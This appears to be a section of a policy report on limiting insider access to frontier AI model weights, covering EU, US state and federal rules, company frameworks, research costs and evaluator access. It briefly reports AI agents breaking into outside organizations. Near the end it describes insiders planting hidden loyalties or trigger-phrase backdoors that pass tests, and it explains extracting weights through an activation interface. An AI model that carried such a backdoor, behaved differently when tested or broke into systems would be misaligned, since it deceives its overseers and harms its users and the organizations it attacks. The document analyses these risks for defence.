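The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers a good deal of freedom in how they apply these measures. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. It must justify any replacement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. It must also describe how its security compares with relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's study as an example. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security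 law requires them, so it can learn things about access that the public cannot.

The developer must also state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders. But the Code does not specify how much access those insiders have, so it is unclear whether a signatory may, like Anthropic, exclude employees who can request the weights.

A model is exempt from these security rules if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but one public release can end the duty to protect many older models.

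### Who signed, and what the regulator has done

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Nvidia is not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

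Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance some other way. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. The Code's wording therefore matters, including its limit on how many people may access model weights, which doesn't specify a number.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

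So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

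The AI Office also required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about AI agents that had broken into outside organizations that summer. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a news story. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI Office has asked how many employees can read the weights, though its questions about security could extend to that.

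### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing, among other subjects, how it approaches securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties," according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model, so the rule should cover a model that customers can use but not download.

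In SB 53, "internal parties" plainly includes employees, but the law does not specify what developers must do about them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that SB 53 requires developers to describe their practices and then follow them, but sets no minimum standard for those practices.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to promise little. If Larkfield wrote that at most 50 people could read its weights, it would break that promise by giving access to a fifty-first, whereas a promise to limit access "as appropriate" would be very hard to break. A company's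 lawyers would probably prefer the vaguer wording even if its security team already enforced the 50-person limit.

SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a Larkfield engineer copied a model onto a drive and disappeared, the theft alone would not qualify, and by the time someone was hurt, it would be too late for the state to help find the drive. The stricter EU Code classes the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

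New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to that of California's law, so it too leaves the choice of access rules to the developer. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards (Mayer Brown, 2025).

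An audit is most useful when the developer has made a specific commitment. If Larkfield's framework required two approvals for every copy of the weights, an auditor could check a year's log of copies for any with only one approval. If the framework required only "robust access controls," the auditor would have to decide what that meant, and another auditor might decide differently.

California and New York do not limit how many people can have access to weights, or require approval or screening. The EU Code requires screening and a limit on the number of people with access, but does not specify that number. It does not require a second approver, even for copying the weights, which seems to be its most important omission. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code and already require a second approver for access to weights, so the Code could have included this rule without adding a new requirement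 for those two companies.

### The White House accord

The federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

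It is too early to tell whether those standards will include a numerical limit on access, an approval rule or a screening requirement. "Internal controls" could include rules on who may copy weights, but could equally mean record-keeping and the approval of new releases. If the standards do cover weights, they would give the outside auditors something specific to check, which the state laws mostly do not.

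The six companies the accord covers include Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the EU Code. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code but are not among the six. Their absence from the accord affects more than their own models, because both run data centers that hold other developers' weights.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia

The laws leave much of the detail to the frameworks that developers publish. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* and Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* all include provisions on protecting weights. The table gives the main ones as they stood in 2025.

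| Developer | What triggers the provision | Who may reach the weights | Headcount limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "High" risk: the model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack | A core research team | No number |
| Meta | "Critical" risk: the model would uniquely enable such an attack | A small group of experts | No number |
| Microsoft | A "high" rating for a tracked capability, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Core researchers, and safety and security teams | No number |
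| Amazon | A critical capability threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research | Authorized staff, in designated permission groups | No number |
| xAI | No capability trigger: the aim is to stop a motivated non-state thief | No group specified | No number |
| Nvidia | The model shows frontier capabilities before release | Essential personnel, at first | No number |

None of these provisions requires a second person's approval, time limits on access, or vetting of the people who handle weights. The companies may well do all three in practice. Amazon and Microsoft are large cloud providers with long experience of controlling administrators' access, and a framework only summarizes what a company is willing to promise. California now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so later editions may be more specific.

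Meta's framework comes closest to a headcount limit, because the group allowed access shrinks as the risk rises. But a core research team might have 20 members or 300, and outsiders can't tell which. Nvidia's term "essential personnel" is even looser, since almost any manager can argue that a team member is essential.

The triggers are a more serious weakness, because most of these companies tighten access once they find that a model is dangerous, usually by testing it. Suppose Larkfield lets 300 people read its checkpoints during training, tests the model in the fifth month, and then cuts the list to 20. Any of the 300 could already have copied a late checkpoint and would still have that copy after losing access. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold should therefore apply the stricter rule from the start of training.

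Stelling and colleagues measured how specific the frameworks of 12 companies are by scoring them against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. For "risk treatment," the part that includes protecting weights, the median was 21 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not promising what a competitor already promises.

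The paper also found many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, and some commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Without internal auditors, the team that grants access to weights might be the only one checking its own compliance with the rules.

These scores cover far more than staff access, and they measure what companies have published, not what they do. A company with strict but unpublished access rules would score badly, so a low score is weak evidence that a company guards its weights poorly. It is much better evidence that outsiders could not show the company had broken a promise.

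### Reporting how many people have access

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a way to make such promises easier to check. Each developer would tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access to its most capable internal models, including the ability to use them, train them further, and access their weights. The count for weights would also cover retired models that are still highly capable. The developer would separately report how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters.

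The counts would be part of a regular report on the risks of using models inside the company. Delaney and colleagues suggest a report at least every three months, a schedule that also appears in the California and New York laws. Their report would group the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity, and the counts would help show how many people have the opportunity to steal a model. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that several of their recommendations go beyond what the law requires.

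Suppose Larkfield reported these figures.

| Kind of access | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Use an unreleased model | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Train it further through a service | 300 | 350 |
| Use a version with weaker safety filters | 60 | 90 |
| Read or copy weights | 45 | 110 |

The number of people who could take the model more than doubled, while the number using it grew by about a fifth. If each person who could take it has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rose from about 20 percent to 42 percent. A regulator who saw these counts could ask Larkfield why access grew so much. Without them, nobody outside Larkfield would know to ask. The reason might be innocent, such as a temporary project to move the weights to new chips, in which case the September figure should fall again.

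Approximate figures are enough for this. If Larkfield rounded 45 to 50, the estimated risk would rise only from 20 to 22 percent. The counts would also help the AI Office enforce the EU Code's headcount limit, because it could see whether a signatory was limiting the number of people with access at all.

Delaney and colleagues would keep the information about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because details of who qualifies for access, how the company vets them and what it monitors could help a malicious employee evade the controls. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (staged attacks on their own systems) for the same reason.

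This argument is strong for the details but weaker for the counts, since a rough figure would help a spy very little. But if an exact count fell from 23 to 22 just after an engineer resigned, an observer could guess that she had been on the list, and she might still know a lot about how the system works. Publishing a range, such as 20 to 50, would mostly prevent this.

Developers may also have self-interested reasons to withhold the figures. A large number would look bad beside a competitor's small one, and after a theft it could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that counted its administrators, its cloud provider's technicians and the AI agents working under its engineers' accounts might report 400, while a careless one reported 40. Publishing figures without a common definition could therefore put the more honest company at a disadvantage.

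Regulators could solve part of this problem by first defining who counts as having access. One count might cover everyone who could read or copy the weights without another person's agreement, including anyone who could grant themselves that ability. A second might cover everyone who could do so with one approval. Larkfield might then report 4 people in the first group and 106 in the second, which is much safer than the reverse, even though the total is the same.

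A regulator would also have to check the reported numbers. Delaney and colleagues warn that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. The EU chapter calls for expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Some of them would need to be able to compare a reported count with the permissions in a developer's systems.

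## What access limits cost: slower research, weaker outside checks and concentrated power

If regulators start counting the people who can access a developer's weights, the developer will want to keep that number low. Restricting access can slow research and prevent outside testers from seeing enough of a model to evaluate it. It also leaves a lot of power with whoever still has access.

### Closed project groups at OpenAI

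The best-known complaints about lost productivity come from OpenAI, and they are mostly about secrecy. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting," which lets employees learn about a project only after the company has admitted them to it. The system isolated code, data and even conversations between teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes the story. People working on o1, a reasoning model from 2024, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

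The new rules reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing." The same person added that OpenAI was gradually giving more people access to the things they needed, but not to the rest. The complaint was therefore partly about all-or-nothing permissions, and OpenAI seems to have reduced the problem by making them more specific while keeping the secrecy. The evidence is thin because it consists of remarks by a few unnamed people, with no count of delayed projects or lost hours.

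In a 2026 statement on the security work that followed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described some of the delays to its research. It stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Monitoring also adds computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored.

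Most of these drawbacks come from containing models rather than from limiting which people can access the weights. OpenAI would have faced them even if only five employees could read its weights.

### Why secrecy about methods costs more

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for research know-how than for weights. Weights can stay on a few servers that most employees never need to access, but know-how is in people's heads, documents and conversations, so protecting it restricts almost everyone's daily work.

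Their framework shows how far access limits could go. At level 4, a developer restricts foreign travel, reviews what employees publish, requires them to report relationships and lets them work remotely only from approved places. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5, researchers may have to live on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive project groups. That last rule is especially awkward for AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas.

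Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 need to read the weights. An access rule that takes up a tenth of those 50 employees' time uses 0.5 percent of the company's working hours. A secrecy rule that takes up 2 percent of everyone's time uses four times as much. The comparison may understate the harm from the access rule, though, because those 50 could be the people whose delays would hurt Larkfield most.

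The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed strongly about the security measures that reduce productivity most. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would reduce productivity, and those who stressed the lost productivity generally accepted that the security was needed. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the loss, which is hard to settle because nobody knows how large the loss is.

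In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that SL5 security, which includes much more than limits on staff access, would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, but said he had no well-calibrated figure. About 5 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security when it introduced its ASL-3 protections. A developer that spent 5 percent of its budget on security would have about 40 percent more left for everything else than one with the same budget that spent a third. Ladish thought companies were very unlikely to reach SL5 under such incentives.

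### Interpretability, the hard case

Limits on access to weights probably do the most harm to interpretability research. A researcher may want to record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next, or alter some of them while the model runs to see how the answer changes. She may also want to edit the weights, for example by setting some to zero and checking whether the model can still add. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists all three abilities among the kinds of access researchers need.

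Popular interpretability tools load the entire model into the researcher's own program, so a command that records an activation runs with the same permissions as one that saves all the weights to a file. These tools therefore fit none of RAND's designs for copy-resistant access. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some standard machine-learning software carries a warning in its documentation that it is not meant for secure environments.

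A narrower tool might return activations while hiding the weights, but this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs, two outputs and four secret weights:

first output = 3 × first input + 1 × second input

second output = 2 × first input + 5 × second input

If the researcher sets the inputs to 1 and 0, the outputs are 3 and 2. If she sets them to 0 and 1, the outputs are 1 and 5. She now has all four weights, although the tool never displayed them. Real layers are much larger and include steps other than multiplication, but the same method works wherever someone can choose what goes into a multiplication and read what comes out. RAND cites researchers who extracted one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, with only ordinary customer access.

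Limiting the total amount of output protects against this trick, since a thief still has to get about as much data out as the weights contain. However, activations take up a great deal of space. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 16,384 activations per layer for each token, at two bytes each:

16,384 × 100 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB per token

A prompt of 1,000 tokens would then produce 3.3 gigabytes of activations. RAND suggested limiting the total output from a one-terabyte model to 10 gigabytes a year, which three such prompts would nearly use up. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, transferring the activations from one prompt would take about 11 months. A researcher under such a limit would have to analyze the activations where the weights are stored and take out only the results.

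### One day under three kinds of restriction

Larkfield's researcher still wants to know why her model got worse at arithmetic. She plans to record its activations on 500 sums in the morning, find the neurons (individual units in a layer) that behave differently when it gets a sum wrong, and switch them off in the afternoon to see what happens.

With a certified interface, an interpretability researcher can use only functions that the security team has checked. If those already include the ones she needs, such as averaging activations and switching off neurons, her work hardly changes. If her results suggest a new kind of measurement, she has to wait until the team has checked the new function, including whether anyone could combine it with others to extract weights. Interpretability methods change quickly, so she would often have to wait.

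An output limit lets her write whatever code she likes. The server compares the 500 sums and sends back a table of perhaps two kilobytes, which arrives in under 20 seconds. But she cannot browse the raw activations, where she might notice something she had not thought to look for. And if she accidentally prints one layer's activations for a 1,000-token prompt, the 33 megabytes of output will use up more than three days of the server's allowance.

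In an isolated room, she can use her normal tools and look at everything, but she has to leave her phone outside and work without the internet or any AI assistant that runs elsewhere. If Larkfield's room has four desks for twelve researchers, each gets less than two days a week there. At SL5 she also needs another authorized person with her. If that colleague only watches, a six-hour session takes twelve hours of staff time.

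She could avoid some of this by developing her method on a small model or one whose weights are public, and running only the finished version on Larkfield's best model. This won't help with behavior that appears only in the largest models. Researchers outside the big developers depend on public weights even more. *Policy Approaches*, from the US government agency NTIA, lists interpretability among the research that restrictions on weights could slow. The NTIA was considering limits on open publication, so its concern applies only indirectly to limits on a company's own staff.

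### Hours lost to waiting

None of these accounts measures how many hours researchers lose to limits on weights. The loss depends on the number of researchers (*N*), the requests each makes per week (*r*), the hours an approval takes (*d*), the share of that time in which the researcher cannot do other useful work (*s*), and the hours an approver spends on each request (*a*):

hours lost per week = *N* × *r* × (*d* × *s* + *a*)

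The table uses invented inputs. It assumes that a team of ten works 400 hours a week in total, that each member makes five requests and wastes half of the time spent waiting, and that an approver spends ten minutes on each request.

| Average delay | Researchers' hours lost | Approvers' hours | Share of the team's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 8 | 4% |
| 2 hours | 50 | 8 | 15% |
| 8 working hours | 200 | 8 | 52% |

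At a 15-minute delay, reading the requests takes more time than waiting for approval, so Larkfield would gain little from faster approvals. Reducing the number of requests would help more. If each researcher planned a week's experiments together and made one request instead of five, Larkfield would lose about 12 hours a week to a two-hour delay instead of 58. But each request would cover more work and be harder to judge, and approvers already tend to stop reading closely when requests become routine.

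The bottom row probably overstates the loss, because someone who expects to wait all day will start something else. But the formula leaves out experiments that researchers never propose because asking for access is too much trouble. That loss could be larger than the loss from waiting, and it would not appear in any log.

Larkfield could easily measure how long requests wait for approval, since its access service already records when each one arrives and when someone approves it. To measure the other drawbacks of the limits, it would have to ask its researchers, who might exaggerate the effects of a rule they dislike.

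### What outside evaluators need to see

Developers also rely on outside organizations to test their models for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defense think tank RUSI. Outside evaluators often get little more access than ordinary customers.

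*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines how much more outside evaluators could learn with deeper access, and distinguishes three levels of access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it adds | Added risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finds the more obvious dangers before release | Low |
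| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible tokens and some activations, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Gives more precise estimates and brings out abilities the model normally hides | The evaluator may work out parts of the model's design |
| White-box | Also read and change any activation, and fine-tune with a custom loss function | Gives the best chance of finding hidden behavior | The evaluator may be able to reconstruct some weights |

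Token probabilities are valuable because dangerous behavior can be rare. If a model gives a particular harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing that answer. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

Evaluators also need time. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

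Giving evaluators more access also creates risks. Someone could steal an evaluator's password, or the developer could forget to close an account when the work ends. An evaluator who tests several companies' models might also accidentally pass know-how from one company to another.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks without handing over the weights. An evaluator could inspect activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices. Their accounts could expire automatically, and a designated employee could handle their questions. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) might eventually allow deeper tests without exposing sensitive information, but they are still cumbersome for large models.

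Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts and had Google's support, reject blanket restrictions. They identify the attacks that each of six types of evaluator access could make possible, which lets a developer choose protections for the specific test. They also separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them, so an evaluator who only needs to observe activations cannot alter the model.

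The two proposals define the deepest access differently: Hurel and colleagues include the weights themselves in white-box access, while the version Charnock and colleagues describe can leave them on the developer's servers. A limit on how many people have access to the weights should therefore count evaluators who can read the weight files, but not those who use a copy-resistant interface.

Such an interface would be hard to build because white-box access includes fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which RAND warned could let someone extract the weights. A strict output limit might make this acceptable, but evaluators would then have the same slow connection as the developer's own researchers and only a few weeks to finish. Supervising them would also take up the time of the people who know the systems best. If Larkfield allowed only 20 people to work directly with its weights, an evaluation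 could occupy several of them just before a release.

### When a few people control the model

A very short access list also raises the political objection that it concentrates power in a few people. If five people at Larkfield could train, change and run its best model without anyone else seeing, they could use a version without safety filters to carry out cyberattacks or gain influence over a government. They could also give the model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally in tests but favor one person or group when it matters.

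Hurel and colleagues list insiders among the people who might manipulate a model in roughly this way. They note that such a change persists and affects everyone who later uses the model. If the model also helped build its successor, it might pass the loyalty on.

Rules against theft do little to prevent this, because nobody has to take the weights anywhere. Approval rules may not help either if the organization's leaders are involved, since a chief executive who appoints both approvers can probably get a request approved. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes cases in which some or all leaders knowingly cooperate.

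Hurel and colleagues quote an earlier warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research." The warning was about outsiders' access, but the worry about power also applies to staff access.

A developer can spread control over its weights without giving more people copies, because a person can approve a training run or read its log without being able to open the weight files. Giving more people unrestricted access would be a poor remedy for concentrated power, since any one of them could steal or alter the weights alone. Larkfield could let 20 people change its models but require approval from someone outside that group before any change to a model it plans to release. Its safety team, a board member and an outside auditor could read the log. From SL2 upward, RAND already requires a log that people can add to but not edit.

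If each person who can see the log independently has a 50 percent chance of noticing and reporting something improper, two people would catch it 75 percent of the time and ten people 99.9 percent. None of them would need a copy of the weights. But they would not be independent if they all worked for the same chief executive, so some of them should be people the chief executive cannot fire. ICANN's outside volunteers have a similar role in protecting the root DNS key.

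Logs may also lack the detail needed to detect misuse. An entry might show that an engineer trained the model on a million examples, but not that 500 of them taught it to favor the company's founder. Detecting that would require examining the examples or testing the finished model. Prompts alone are unlikely to reveal a loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase. If the phrase has four words, each from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. Charnock and colleagues consider such backdoors very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data. They consider them easier to find with white-box access. A developer that gives very few of its own staff access therefore has more reason to let outsiders examine the model closely.

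Somebody could still alter the model after the evaluators finish. To guard against this, Larkfield could compute a cryptographic hash of the weight files, a short string that changes if even one weight does. It could give the hash to the evaluators during testing and have an auditor check it against the files on Larkfield's servers after release.
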